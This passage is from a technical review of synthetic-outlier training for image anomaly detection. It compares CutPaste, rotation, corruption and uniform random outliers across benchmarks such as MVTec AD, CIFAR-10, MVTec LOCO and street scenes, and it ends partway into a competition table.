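Tuning can't make up for an augmentation that can't produce the defect. CutDiff always darkens the image, but oil stains on tiles are brighter than their surroundings, and ST-SSAD scored 55.4% on them. On metal contamination in carpets, ST-SSAD scored 7.6%, so it almost always rated a contaminated carpet as more normal than a clean one. Deep SVDD, which uses no synthetic outliers, scored 73.9% on the same defect.

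The comparison methods were also weak. CutPaste with random settings averaged 54.6% AUROC across the five types of grid defect, whereas Li and colleagues had reported 99.9% for ordinary CutPaste on grids. Testing one defect type at a time can't explain the gap, because the AUROC for all defects together is a weighted average of the AUROCs for each type. ST-SSAD averaged 87.5% on grids, also below that 99.9% figure. The experiment therefore shows that tuning can improve a weak detector, but not that tuning beats a good augmentation chosen by hand.

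### Where the unlabelled outliers would come from

Both remedies need unlabelled images that already include the outliers. This is realistic for a factory searching last year's photographs for defective parts, but less realistic for a detector that has to be ready before the first defect appears. Settings tuned on this month's images also may not suit a new kind of defect that turns up next month.

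The share of outliers in the test data also affects DSV. About 73% of the MVTec AD test images are defective, so in DSV's approximate formulas the discordance has a weight of about 0.36 and the separability a weight of about 0.44. If one image in a thousand were defective, the weights would be 0.0005 and 0.03. Ordinary variation between normal images could then easily hide the differences between good and bad augmentations.

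ST-SSAD has a similar weakness, because its loss averages over all the unlabelled images. Yoo and colleagues varied the number of synthetic outliers in the calculation, and the average over eight cable defects stayed between 66.5% and 70.3%. But they didn't test the case where real outliers are rare. A user could raise the share of real outliers by collecting suspicious images, but would need some way to find them, which is the detector's job.

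The graph study's own method, AutoGAD, also works on data that contain the outliers. It chooses the settings that leave the widest gap between the highest outlier scores and the rest, relative to their spread. This needs no labels or synthetic outliers, but the images above the gap may not be the outliers the user cares about.

### Alignment on natural classes

Yoo and colleagues could measure alignment when they made the test outliers with a known function. No known function turns dogs into ships, so for natural classes they mostly infer alignment from the results. Detectors trained with geometric augmentations detect new classes best, so they conclude that these augmentations are better aligned with those classes. This reasoning is circular if alignment is then used to explain why the augmentations work.

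Explanations are easy to find after the fact, and an account that can explain any result this way predicts very little. Yoo and colleagues say Cutout helps separate 0s from 3s because erasing part of a 0 can make it look like a 3. For ST-SSAD, Yoo and colleagues say upside-down 2s resemble 6s, although an upside-down 2 looks more like another 2. Someone could similarly explain DeepSAD's 93.8% on Cutout outliers after GEOM training by arguing that a shifted image may have a blank strip at its edge.

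Over the 360 tasks with natural classes, CutPaste-scar was among the three best augmentations for the denoising autoencoder but made DeepSAD perform worse than it did with no augmentation. Alignment, as they define it, depends only on the synthetic and real outliers, so it can't explain this difference alone, and the detector must matter too.

As another independent check, Yoo and colleagues measured the maximum mean discrepancy between altered images and the test outliers, using features from a network that was pretrained on ImageNet and played no part in the detection. This distance is small when two sets of features have similar distributions. Rotation had the smallest average distance of the 13 augmentations, 1.04, compared with 1.23 for unaltered images. Ranking the augmentations by this distance and by their effect on detection gives a correlation of about 0.7 for the denoising autoencoder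 and just under 0.5 for DeepSAD.

This supports the alignment account, but the averages depend mainly on two datasets, handwritten digits and clothing, where the distances are several times larger than on the others. On CIFAR-10, rotated images were no closer to the outliers (a distance of 0.267) than unaltered images (0.265), yet rotation improved both detectors more than any other augmentation did.

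A weaker claim fits the evidence better, namely that synthetic outliers need to differ from normal images in the same direction as the real ones but need not look like them. An autoencoder trained on flips detected inverted colours with an AUROC of 88.9%, and in its features the real outliers lay between the normal images and the flipped ones. Detectors with this arrangement also had the best DSV values. The weaker claim would explain how CutPaste can work even though its outliers hardly overlap with real defects in Li and colleagues' feature plot.

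This version can be circular too, because the direction comes from the features of a detector already trained on the synthetic outliers. A fair test would measure direction in a fixed network before training, use it to predict which augmentation will work, and only then look at the scores. Wahyudi and colleagues came close to such a test when they measured the angles between synthetic and real defects, but they covered only three groups of products.

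## Whether the kind of shift decides which augmentation works

If CutPaste worked best for pixel-level shifts and rotation worked best for semantic-level shifts, users could choose an augmentation just from knowing which kind of shift to expect.

The best-known evidence for such a rule comes from Li and colleagues, who tested both augmentations on both standard benchmarks. The table gives AUROC in per cent, and the CutPaste result on MVTec AD is for the three-way version.

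| | MVTec AD | One-class CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CutPaste | 95.2 | 69.4 |
| Rotation prediction | 73.1 | 91.3 |
| Cutout | 71.3 | 60.2 |

CutPaste scores 22 points higher than rotation on MVTec AD and 22 points lower on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues conclude that finding defects and finding new classes need different algorithms and augmentations. But an augmentation of the right kind can still be a bad choice. Cutout is also a local edit, and it did slightly worse than rotation at finding defects.

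### What the two benchmarks measure

A defective screw in MVTec AD usually differs from a good one in a small region, and the good screws look much alike, so a detector can do well mostly by checking local texture and flagging any unusual patch. In one-class CIFAR-10, an anomaly is an object from a different class, and the normal images vary a great deal. If dogs are the normal class, a detector that flagged every unusual patch would flag a dog wearing a collar or sitting behind a fence, so attending to what the object is works better.

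The benchmarks also differ in resolution and number of training images, which could matter. On a CIFAR-10 image, a square patch covering 2% to 15% of the area is about 5 to 12 pixels wide, and a CutPaste scar shrunk in proportion would be at most 2 pixels wide.

The pose of the objects probably matters more than the kind of shift. Li and colleagues blame part of rotation's low score on objects with no fixed alignment, such as screws, and their results for individual categories support this.

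| MVTec AD categories | Rotation | Three-way CutPaste | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five textures | 62.3 | 97.0 | 34.7 |
| Three objects at random angles (screws, hazelnuts, metal nuts) | 64.0 | 94.3 | 30.3 |
| The other seven objects | 84.8 | 94.4 | 9.6 |

The textures and the randomly placed objects make up about half the categories but account for four-fifths of CutPaste's lead. Much of the cross-over may therefore depend on whether the normal images have a standard orientation, not on the kind of outlier.

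Pose can't explain all of CutPaste's lead, which is still almost 10 points on the other seven objects. Capsules lie in a roughly fixed pose, yet rotation scored only 71.8% on them. It scored 95.0% on bottles, despite their symmetry. Perhaps the network used reflections to determine which way the bottle was facing, and damage to the glass disturbed those reflections.

### Exceptions within each benchmark

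Rotation beat three-way CutPaste on two MVTec AD categories, toothbrushes and cables. On toothbrushes, rotation scored 99.1% and CutPaste 98.3%. That gap amounts to about three of the test's 360 pairs of normal and defective images, and is within the variation between training runs. The gap on cables, 85.3% to 80.6%, is more reliable. Some defective cables have missing parts, which changes the object's layout, so rotation may have an advantage there. But the plain version of CutPaste, without the thin scars, scored 87.1% on cables and 99.2% on toothbrushes. These results are therefore evidence against adding scars for these products, but not against local edits in general.

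The exception on CIFAR-10 is more serious. In the UNODE tests by Mirzaei and colleagues, rotation beat CutPaste but scored 87.9%, compared with 91.4% without synthetic outliers. A user who followed the rule would have chosen the better of the two augmentations and still made the detector worse.

### Pixel corruption that helps to detect new classes

Hebbalaguppe, Ghosal and colleagues (2022), in *A Novel Data Augmentation Technique for Out-of-Distribution Sample Detection using Compounded Corruptions*, used damaged pixels to train detectors for new classes. Their method makes an outlier in two steps:

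1. Take photographs $x_A$ and $x_B$ from two different normal classes, and copy a rectangle from $x_B$ into the same place in $x_A$.
2. Corrupt the result with an effect such as fog, snow, noise, blur or low contrast, at a random strength.

With a mask $M$ that is 0 inside the rectangle and 1 elsewhere, and a random corruption $C$, the outlier is

$$\tilde{x} = C\big(M \odot x_A + (1-M) \odot x_B\big).$$

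The detector is a classifier with one output for each normal class and one extra output for outliers. It learns to assign every outlier to the extra class, and the probability of that class is the outlier score. With all ten CIFAR-10 classes as normal, the network has eleven outputs.

The test outliers were images of house numbers, plus objects and scenes from other datasets, cropped or resized to the size of CIFAR-10 images. The table compares sources of training outliers using the same network. The last column gives the share of outliers detected when the detector accepts 95% of normal images.

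| Training outliers | AUROC | Outliers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Copied rectangle, then corruption | 99.5 | 98.4 |
| Corruption alone | 99.4 | 98.0 |
| Cutout | 94.8 | 80.8 |
| Gaussian noise alone | 93.2 | 71.5 |
| CutMix (a rectangle from another image) | 92.7 | 83.2 |
| Random erasing | 68.1 | 41.9 |

Training on corrupted images alone works nearly as well as the full method. Fog and blur leave every object in place, so these outliers are pixel-level shifts, and a detector trained on them was excellent at detecting images from unfamiliar datasets. Results for the local and pixel-level augmentations range from 68.1% to 99.4%, which is also a wider spread than the gap between CutPaste and rotation on either benchmark.

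Hebbalaguppe and colleagues argue that this result arises because corruption moves a normal image a short distance in many directions, so the outliers surround each normal class and the network must learn a tight boundary around it. They illustrate this in a two-dimensional toy problem by measuring the total area that a network classifies as normal despite containing no normal training points. The area was 5.65 for a network trained without outliers, 8.20 with the mixing step alone, 0.40 with corruption alone and 0.37 with both.

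It is hard to tell from the tests how much the detector learned about objects. Images from another dataset differ from CIFAR-10 in their cameras, cropping and resizing as well as in their subjects, and a detector trained on corrupted pixels may be reacting to how the images were taken and processed. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues show that a detector trained with domestic cats as a normal class flagged a cougar, a tiger and a lioness, but those are only three pictures from the internet. A better test would use a new class photographed in the same way as the normal ones.

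### Severe corruption in medical images

Medical images allow something closer to that test. In *Know Your Space*, Narayanaswamy, Mubarka and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on ten medical datasets and tested them on two kinds of outlier: new classes from the same kind of image, such as a skin disease missing from the training data, and images from another modality, such as a chest X-ray given to a classifier of skin lesions.

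Their detectors score an image by its energy. If $z_k$ is the network's raw output for class $k$, then, with the usual scaling constant set to 1,

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k},$$

and a higher energy means a more abnormal image. Outputs of 5 and 1 give an energy of about −5.0, while outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give about −1.2. Training penalises outliers whose energy is below −7. It also penalises extra normal examples, which Narayanaswamy and colleagues call inliers, if their energy is above −20.

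The paper compares two places to make the outliers. Latent-space outliers are vectors drawn from the edges of each class in the network's representation, so they never exist as images. Pixel-space outliers are altered images. The paper's own method either distorts a training image heavily and shuffles it in 16 pieces, or passes it through a large random filter that destroys its texture.

The table averages AUROC over the ten datasets.

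| Outliers | Extra normal examples | Change of modality | New class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-space | None | 67.6 | 58.0 |
| Pixel-space | None | 89.8 | 59.9 |
| Pixel-space | Altered images | 82.3 | 70.7 |
| Pixel-space | Latent-space | 98.5 | 86.5 |

Moving the outliers from latent space to pixel space improved detection by 22 points for a change of modality but only 2 for new classes. For new classes, the choice of extra normal examples made a much larger difference. The way images were altered may also differ between rows, since the second and third use a procedure from earlier work.

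Narayanaswamy and colleagues attribute the gain on modality shifts to the variety of the pixel-space outliers. The gain isn't reliable across datasets. With kidney tissue as the normal data, the detector in the second row scored 13.7% on retina scans, so it usually rated a retina as more normal than a kidney. Their full method scored 77.6%.

A chest X-ray among skin lesions is a semantic-level shift because it shows a different subject, but its colours and textures are also very different. Together, the medical results and those of Hebbalaguppe and colleagues suggest that corrupted images help to detect outliers whose low-level appearance is unusual, whether or not the subject has changed. The labels "pixel-level" and "semantic-level" don't separate these cases, because one outlier can differ in both respects.

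### False alarms on harmless shifts

A detector that reacts to unusual low-level appearance may also react to fog or a new camera. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues measured a similar effect by testing detectors trained on CIFAR-10, which includes dogs and horses, on dogs and horses from PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They counted flagging these images as a success. The table gives the share that each detector flagged, with the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images.

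| Detector | Dogs flagged | Horses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 37.7 | 24.1 |
| Generalized ODIN (no outliers in training) | 74.7 | 65.1 |
| Compounded Corruptions | 78.5 | 73.3 |

For a user who wants to accept any picture of a dog, nearly four in five of these images would be false alarms, about twice the plain classifier's rate. But Generalized ODIN flagged almost as many without training on any outliers, so synthetic outliers are not the only cause.

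When Hebbalaguppe and colleagues trained their detector on the PACS photographs and used the PACS sketches as outliers, it scored an AUROC of 57.8%, compared with 99.9% for Generalized ODIN. They admit that this failure to detect a shift is a weakness, but someone who considers a sketched horse to be a horse would prefer the lower score. The same detector scored 96.0% on paintings, so it does not consistently ignore changes of style.

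Narayanaswamy and colleagues also treat a possibly harmless shift as something to detect. They trained on tissue images from four hospitals and used a fifth hospital's images as outliers, and their method beat the others by roughly 7 to 35 points. If a hospital installed such a detector to catch unfamiliar diseases, the detector might flag ordinary slides because they were stained or scanned differently.

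Training on semantic-level outliers can cause the same trouble. Gao, Li and colleagues (2024, *Generalize or Detect?*) studied networks that label every pixel of a street scene and should report uncertainty about unknown objects. Networks trained with outliers became too uncertain about known objects that looked different, such as cars in unusual colours or pedestrians in unusual clothes. By contrast, networks trained to cope with changes of scene often failed to detect unknown objects.

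Their remedy is to show the network both kinds of change at once. An image generator redraws a training scene with different weather, time of day or surroundings, and adds an unfamiliar object. Let $u_o$ be the network's uncertainty about an outlier pixel, $u_i$ its uncertainty about a known object in an original image, and $u_c$ its uncertainty about a known object in a redrawn one. For one pixel of each sort, the loss is

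$$\big[\lambda_1 - (u_o - u_i)\big]_+ + \big[\lambda_2 - (u_o - u_c)\big]_+ + \big[\lambda_3 + (u_c - u_i)\big]_+ ,$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero and the three $\lambda$ are margins. The first two terms keep outliers above known objects, and the third stops the redrawn objects from becoming more uncertain than the originals. Take $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$ and $\lambda_3 = 0$, and suppose the uncertainties are 2.0 for an unknown animal, 0.2 for a car and 1.5 for a car in fog. The loss is 1.8, nearly all of it because of the fog. If training lowers the uncertainty about the foggy car to 0.3, the loss falls to 0.1. Gao and colleagues report better results than earlier methods both at detecting unknown objects and at labelling known ones.

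### Detection in corrupted images

Mirzaei and colleagues tested many one-class detectors on CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 corrupted by effects such as fog, snow, noise and blur. The table compares AUROC on the clean and corrupted images.

| Detector | Clean | Corrupted | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNODE, from scratch | 95.4 | 88.9 | 6.5 |
| CSI | 94.3 | 83.6 | 10.7 |
| Golan and El-Yaniv's transformation prediction | 86.0 | 53.5 | 32.5 |
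| FITYMI | 99.1 | 75.8 | 23.3 |
| DN2 (no synthetic outliers) | 92.5 | 83.4 | 9.1 |
| PatchCore (no synthetic outliers) | 67.2 | 57.8 | 9.4 |

UNODE did best on the corrupted images and lost the fewest points, even though its pool of augmentations includes noise and blur. PatchCore's low score is weak evidence about the effect of corruption, because it already did poorly on clean CIFAR-10 images. CSI and transformation prediction both use rotation, yet one lost 11 points and the other 33, so the augmentation alone doesn't determine how well a detector handles corruption.

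However, this test doesn't measure false alarms. It appears to corrupt both the normal images and the outliers, which can leave their ranking unchanged. Suppose normal images score 0.1 and 0.2, outliers score 0.5 and 0.6, and the threshold is 0.35. If fog adds 0.5 to every score, the AUROC stays at 100%, but the detector flags every normal image. A direct test would set the threshold using clean normal images and count how many foggy normal images score above it.

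The results for individual corruptions are only weak evidence on whether training on noise lowers scores on noisy images. The pretrained version of UNODE scored 96.9% on clean images, and its worst results included 75.5% with impulse noise (random black and white specks), 82.4% with speckle noise and 85.3% with shot noise. But low contrast, which isn't in the pool, also reduced the score to 80.6%, while Gaussian blur, which belongs to a type in the pool, reduced it only to 91.5%. The noise scores may be low simply because noise destroys more of a small image.

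The matching results for CIFAR-100-C contain a mistake. Eight of the 20 rows repeat the CIFAR-10-C scores for all 17 corruptions, although the normal classes are different. The reported CIFAR-100-C average of 85.2% is therefore unreliable.

### Changed lighting and viewpoint in factories

Recent industrial tests show that detectors that don't use synthetic outliers also have trouble with harmless shifts. *SPARC* (2026) compares published results for PatchCore, which scored 99.1% on MVTec AD but 71.0% on AeBAD-S, a dataset where the background, lighting and viewpoint change between training and use. PatchCore's score for outlining defects fell from 92.7% on MVTec AD to 53.8% on MVTec AD 2. The products and defects differ between these datasets, so lighting alone can't explain the drop, but comparisons within AeBAD-S and MVTec AD 2 also found large losses under new viewpoints and lighting.

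*Renormaly* (2026) traces much of the problem to the normal images that a detector uses for comparison. If those images come from the old camera setup, the detector treats the new setup itself as a deviation. Adding a few normal images from the new setup recovered most of the lost accuracy without retraining the detector. This should work for any detector that scores images by their distance from stored normal ones, including some trained on synthetic outliers.

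A classifier that makes no such comparison may be less sensitive to the camera. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* trains one on normal products and on edited images with missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. The classifier's AUROC was 94.9% on clean images and 94.1% under changed capture conditions, though its clean score was 1.5 to 2.8 points below those of two rival detectors. These figures come from the version also trained with changes of zoom and brightness, so the synthetic outliers alone don't explain why the drop was small. Still, the result shows that a detector trained on synthetic outliers can remain stable, at least when it also learns which changes to ignore.

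### An experiment to separate the causes

No comparison described so far varies only the kind of real outlier. Yoo and colleagues came closest in the part of their 420-task study that used outliers made with known functions, but those outliers were artificial.

A better experiment would use one dataset with both kinds of real outlier. For example, researchers could photograph several hundred intact mugs of one design, upright and from the side. The pixel-level outliers would be chipped and cracked mugs of that design, and the semantic-level outliers would be intact jugs and teapots. Researchers could measure false alarms on a further set of photographs of intact mugs in dimmer light. They would use the same camera, resolution and background for all the photographs.

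The researchers would then train one detector design four times: with no synthetic outliers, with CutPaste, with rotation, and with both. Let $C$ and $R$ be the AUROC with CutPaste and with rotation, and let the subscripts stand for the two kinds of test outlier. The quantity of interest is

$$D = (C_{\text{pixel}} - R_{\text{pixel}}) - (C_{\text{semantic}} - R_{\text{semantic}}).$$

In Li and colleagues' results, $D$ is 44 points, but each bracket comes from a different dataset. If $D$ were still large for the mugs, with CutPaste better at detecting the cracks and rotation better at detecting the jugs, the kind of shift would explain the cross-over. If the same augmentation were better on both, the cross-over would be due more to the datasets.

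Repeating the experiment with mugs photographed at random angles would test the effect of pose. If rotation then stopped helping with jugs and teapots, a user would need to know how the normal images are oriented as well as what kind of outlier to expect.

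## Whether detectors trained this way catch novelty unlike their training outliers

A bottle factory that trains its detector on pasted patches will eventually meet a fault that looks nothing like one, such as a bottle with the wrong label. Supporters of synthetic outliers expect the detector to flag it anyway, because it has learned what normal bottles look like. Few benchmark scores test this expectation, because researchers usually know what kind of outlier a benchmark contains when they choose the augmentation, and they often change the network and the scoring rule at the same time.

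### What a fair test needs

A fair test would meet these conditions:

- The test outliers come from a process unrelated to the one that made the training outliers. The hearts and digits that Li and colleagues pasted onto products don't qualify, because CutPaste also pastes.
- The researchers fix the augmentation and its settings before they see any test scores.
- They also train the same detector without synthetic outliers, and report both results.

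CSI's result on CIFAR-10 comes close to showing that detectors can catch novelty unlike their training outliers, since rotating a cat doesn't produce a ship and the rotated copies still improved detection. But rotation was already the usual choice for that benchmark. Yoo and colleagues provide better evidence because they tried mismatched augmentations and reported every combination. Detection got worse slightly more often than it improved, though their test outliers were artificial too.

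Detectors also need to be tested on more than one kind of outlier. In *Expecting The Unexpected*, Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) tested detectors on five kinds of shift away from ImageNet photographs: new classes, adversarial attacks, computer-generated images, corruptions, and photographs that show objects from two known classes at once. With a vision transformer as the classifier, the ViM detector scored an AUROC of 95.8% on new classes, 79.8% on corruptions and 56.9% on adversarial attacks. Another detector, which averages Mahalanobis distances over all the network's layers, scored 95.6% on corruptions but 26.1% on photographs with two known classes, so it usually rated those photographs as more normal than ordinary images.

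These detectors didn't train on any outliers. A detector can therefore be narrow for reasons unrelated to synthetic outliers, which is why the version trained without them is an important comparison. Guille-Escuret and colleagues also point out a possible weakness in CSI. It treats a short representation vector as a sign of an outlier, which helps it detect new classes, but adversarial images may have unusually long vectors.

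### Outliers scattered everywhere

In principle there is a way to make training outliers that favour no particular kind of novelty: scatter them evenly over the whole space of possible inputs. If the space is a unit cube and the outliers are uniform, their density $q(x)$ is 1 everywhere. The best output of a binary classifier, $q(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$ with $p$ the density of normal data, then becomes

$$g^*(x) = \frac{1}{p(x) + 1}.$$

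The classifier outputs 0.2 where the normal density is 4, 0.8 where the density is 0.25, and 1 where there are no normal data. It has become a density estimator and flags every empty region, which removes the extrapolation problem.

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel developed this idea into a general theory in 2005. Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2025), who extend it in *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, give the key inequality in a slightly more general form. Let $N_f$ be the region that a classifier $f$ accepts as normal, and $\{p > \rho\}$ the region where the normal density really exceeds a threshold $\rho$, known as a level set. Let $R(f)$ be the classifier's error rate at telling normal data from scattered outliers, and $R^*$ the lowest rate possible. Then

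$$\text{size}\big(N_f \,\triangle\, \{p > \rho\}\big) \le C\,\big(R(f) - R^*\big)^{\kappa/(\kappa+1)},$$

where $\triangle$ picks out the places where the two regions disagree, $C$ is a constant, and $\kappa$ is larger when few inputs are close calls. (The 2025 paper prints the inequality the other way round, which wouldn't support its conclusion.) As the classifier approaches the lowest possible error, its boundary approaches the true boundary of the normal data.

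Covering the space of images with random outliers would take too many of them. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so splitting the range of each into a low half and a high half divides the space into $2^{3072}$ cells, a number with 925 digits. Any sample of uniform random images that a computer could hold would leave nearly all the cells empty, and every image in it would look like static. A network can learn to recognise static without learning anything about cats, much as the classifier that Hendrycks and colleagues trained on noisy images memorised the noise.

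### Random outliers added to known ones

Lau and colleagues study the case where a user has normal data and a few real outliers of one known type. In their medical example, a clinic trains a classifier to distinguish healthy patients from patients with high blood pressure. A patient with very low blood pressure then arrives. Such readings are rare among healthy patients but even rarer among patients with high blood pressure, so the classifier confidently labels this patient healthy.

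Their remedy is to mix uniform random outliers in with the known ones. If $h$ is the density of the known outliers and $\tilde{s}$ their share of the mixture, the training outliers have density

$$q(x) = \tilde{s}\,h(x) + (1 - \tilde{s}).$$

If the healthy density at the low reading is 0.1 and the known-outlier density is 0.001, their ratio without random outliers is 100, so the reading is classed as healthy. With equal shares of known and random outliers, $q$ is about 0.5 and the ratio falls to 0.2, so the reading is classed as abnormal. The random outliers also smooth the function the network has to learn. Without them, that function jumps where normal data and known outliers touch without overlapping, and no continuous function can approximate the jump closely.

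The main theorem describes how fast the trained network approaches the best classifier. Let $n$ be the size of the smallest of the three groups (normal data, known outliers and random outliers), $d$ the number of dimensions, and $\alpha$ the smoothness of the function to be learned. With high probability,

$$R(f) - R^* = O\left(\left(\frac{(\log n)^4}{n}\right)^{\frac{\alpha(\kappa+1)}{d + \alpha(\kappa+2)}}\right).$$

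The dimension is in the denominator of the exponent, so the guarantee weakens quickly as the dimension grows. With $\alpha = \kappa = 1$ and ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound takes about 6 times as much data in 2 dimensions, 91 times as much in 10, and more than $10^{154}$ times as much in 1,024, the size of the image features in Lau and colleagues' experiments. They note that the rate matches the best that earlier theory allows, so a better proof wouldn't remove the problem without stronger assumptions about the data.

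The theorem also doesn't cover outliers that fall where normal data are common. It guarantees that the detector will flag rare inputs, which is useful only if the faults a user cares about are rare in the chosen representation.

The detectors did better in experiments than the bound would suggest. Lau and colleagues trained them on normal data and known outliers, then tested them mostly on other types of outlier, using five datasets of network traffic, medical records, product images and text. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, where random guessing gets a score equal to the share of outliers in the test data. The table shows the results for network attacks.

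| Type of attack | Guessing | Known outliers only | With random outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service (new) | 43.1 | 34.5 | 79.3 |
| Probing (new) | 19.7 | 18.0 | 64.9 |
| Remote access (new) | 21.8 | 54.3 | 60.9 |
| Privilege escalation (known) | 0.7 | 60.9 | 48.6 |

Without random outliers, the classifier did worse than guessing on two of the new attacks. Adding them made it much better on both but worse on the attack it had already seen. One random outlier per thousand real training examples was enough to raise the score on denial of service to 74.4%.

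Across all five datasets, the plain classifier improved on 19 of 24 new types of outlier, but DeepSAD, which also appears in the study by Yoo and colleagues, improved on only 9.

For MVTec AD, the outliers were scattered among features from DINOv2, a large image network trained on unlabelled photographs. The plain classifier's score on cables rose from 79.5% to 86.8%. So few outliers can be enough probably because normal products occupy a small, compact region in a good feature space, and a rough boundary around it may be sufficient.

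This experiment meets all the conditions for a fair test. Uniform noise doesn't resemble a bent wire, the number of outliers came from the theory, and each detector had a comparison version trained without the synthetic outliers. But that version was trained on one real type of outlier, which Ye and colleagues found can bias a detector, so some of the gain may come from correcting that bias. The result is encouraging for random outliers in feature space, but it doesn't necessarily carry over to pasted patches or rotated images, which cover far less of that space.

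*BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) also works in feature space, but its outliers cover a much smaller region. Each is a mixture $\lambda h_i + (1-\lambda) h_j$ of the features of two images from different normal classes. In a well-trained classifier, the features of every class lie at about the same distance from a common centre, so a mixture lies closer to that centre. With ten evenly spread classes, the midpoint between two of them lies at about two-thirds of the usual distance. An extra part of the network, used only during training, learns to give such mixtures shorter features. The method beats earlier detectors that use no real outliers, especially when the new classes resemble the normal ones. Because its outliers lie between known classes by design, it assumes a particular kind of novelty, which training on uniform outliers does not.

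### Street objects left out of training

A direct way to test generalisation is to remove some types of outlier from training and see whether the detector still finds them. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) did this in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*. They asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street and got 90 classes, such as animals and household items. They then used Stable Diffusion to paint these objects into street photographs, either on empty road or in place of a car or pedestrian. An object detector, which draws a box around each thing it finds, learned to put all the painted objects into one extra class.

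The generator sometimes failed to replace an object. For example, it might paint another car when prompted to replace a car with a penguin. A second model, Grounding DINO, checked each result, and Ilyas and colleagues restored the original picture where the old object had come back. This avoids mislabelled outliers, which are a risk with generators that work close to the normal data.

Twenty of the 90 classes also appear in the real photographs used for testing. The table gives the average precision of DINO-DETR, a detector that works from images alone and is unrelated to DINOv2. Average precision depends on both finding objects and placing the boxes accurately, so the numbers are much lower than typical AUROCs.

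| Synthetic outliers in training | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | LostAndFound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 2.4 | 5.2 |
| All 90 classes | 48.7 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Without the 20 classes in the tests | 47.2 | 25.8 | 30.5 |
| Without 20 other classes | 48.3 | 25.9 | 31.5 |

Training on synthetic outliers improved detection by 24 to 37 points. Removing the classes that appear in the tests from those outliers reduced the gain by at most 1.5 points, so the detector had not just memorised a list of objects.

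Ilyas and colleagues repeated the test with Grounding DINO, which also takes text as input, and its scores dropped more. On LostAndFound, its score fell from 29.2 to 25.6 when the overlapping classes were removed, and to 25.1 when 20 unrelated classes were removed instead. Since removing unrelated classes hurt at least as much, the more likely cause is the loss of variety. But both reduced versions did slightly worse than Grounding DINO with no extra training, which scored 26.4.

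This is good evidence that detection transfers from one object to another, but not that it transfers from one kind of shift to another, because the 70 remaining classes and the test outliers are all unfamiliar objects standing in a street. A detector that has learned "a compact thing on the road that is neither a vehicle nor a person" can find a sheep after training on penguins, but there is no obvious reason it would notice a car without a wheel or a traffic light with its colours in the wrong order. DINO-DETR had also been pretrained on a large general collection of labelled objects, so some of the removed classes may not have been new to it.

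### Missing and misplaced parts

MVTec LOCO is a better dataset for testing transfer between kinds of shift. Its publisher, MVTec, divides the anomalies into structural ones, such as scratches, dents and contamination, and logical ones, which break a rule about the product. A logical anomaly might be a missing part or a permitted part in the wrong place. One of the five products is a bottle of juice whose label must show the right fruit. Another is a box with 15 compartments that should each hold exactly one pushpin, so a compartment with two is anomalous even though no surface is damaged.

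DRAEM's synthetic outliers are patches of foreign texture, which don't imitate logical anomalies. *Template-Based Feature Aggregation Network for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2026) lists DRAEM's AUROC as 72.8% on logical anomalies and 74.4% on structural ones. PatchCore, which doesn't use synthetic outliers, scored 69.0% on logical anomalies and 82.0% on structural ones.

DRAEM's scores on scratches and missing parts in MVTec LOCO differ by less than two points, whereas one would expect a wide gap if it could find only what its training outliers resemble. But its score on the kind of defect it was built for fell by more than 23 points, from 98.0% on MVTec AD. Most of its trouble with MVTec LOCO therefore seems to come from the products rather than from the logical anomalies. DRAEM's reconstruction network might also respond to a misplaced part whatever the training damage looked like. Without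 a DRAEM trained on undamaged images for comparison, nobody can say how much the synthetic outliers contributed.

Detectors can score much higher when the synthetic outliers break the product's rules. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* bases its outliers on a written description of each product. A language model generates 20 violations of the description, such as "One compartment contains two pushpins", and an image editor applies them to normal photographs. A person then checks the results with another model's help. The classifier learns each type of violation as a separate class, and its outlier score is the total probability it assigns to these classes.

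The table shows AUROC on logical anomalies, first on ordinary test images and then on a mixture in which some images are darker or zoomed out.

| Detector | Ordinary images | Mixed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 97.7 | 68.1 |
| SALAD | 96.4 | 62.3 |
| Classifier trained on edited images | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| The same, without brightness or zoom changes in training | 93.2 | 92.5 |
| LogSAD (no training) | 89.2 | 73.9 |
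| PatchCore | 75.4 | 65.7 |
| AnomalyCLIP (no images of the product) | 57.3 | 54.3 |

The top three methods all use synthetic outliers designed for logical faults. CSAD pastes extra components into images, and SALAD erases or adds components in a map of the product's parts. This fits the view that synthetic outliers need to resemble real outliers, at least in the rule they break. The test doesn't support a stronger conclusion, because *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* has no separate results for real faults missing from its list of violations.

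Synthetic outliers may not be the main reason for strong detection. The same paper quotes published results of 98.1% for PSAD, which learns to outline parts from a few labelled images, and 95.8% for SAM-LAD, which matches the objects in an image with those in similar normal images. The strong detectors all have some representation of which parts are present and where.

A detector specialised for logical faults can also get worse at finding ordinary ones. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026) describes a detector with separate branches for each. On MVTec AD, the structural branches scored 99.1% alone, but the score fell to 78.4% when the logical branches were switched on.

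### New defects with hidden labels

The test labels of MVTec AD 2 are hidden, which makes it hard to choose an augmentation by its test score. *From Benchmarks to Reality* (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2025 competition allowed each account two submissions a week. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) describes eight inspection tasks, which include transparent and overlapping objects and some extremely small defects.

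The competition scored how well a detector marks defective pixels, using the harmonic mean of precision (the share of marked pixels that are defective) and recall (the share of defective pixels it marks). Entrants had to choose a threshold, which AUROC does not require. The table gives the competition score for selected older detectors and competition entries.

| Detector | Synthetic outliers in training | Same lighting | Mixed lighting |
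|---|---|---|---|
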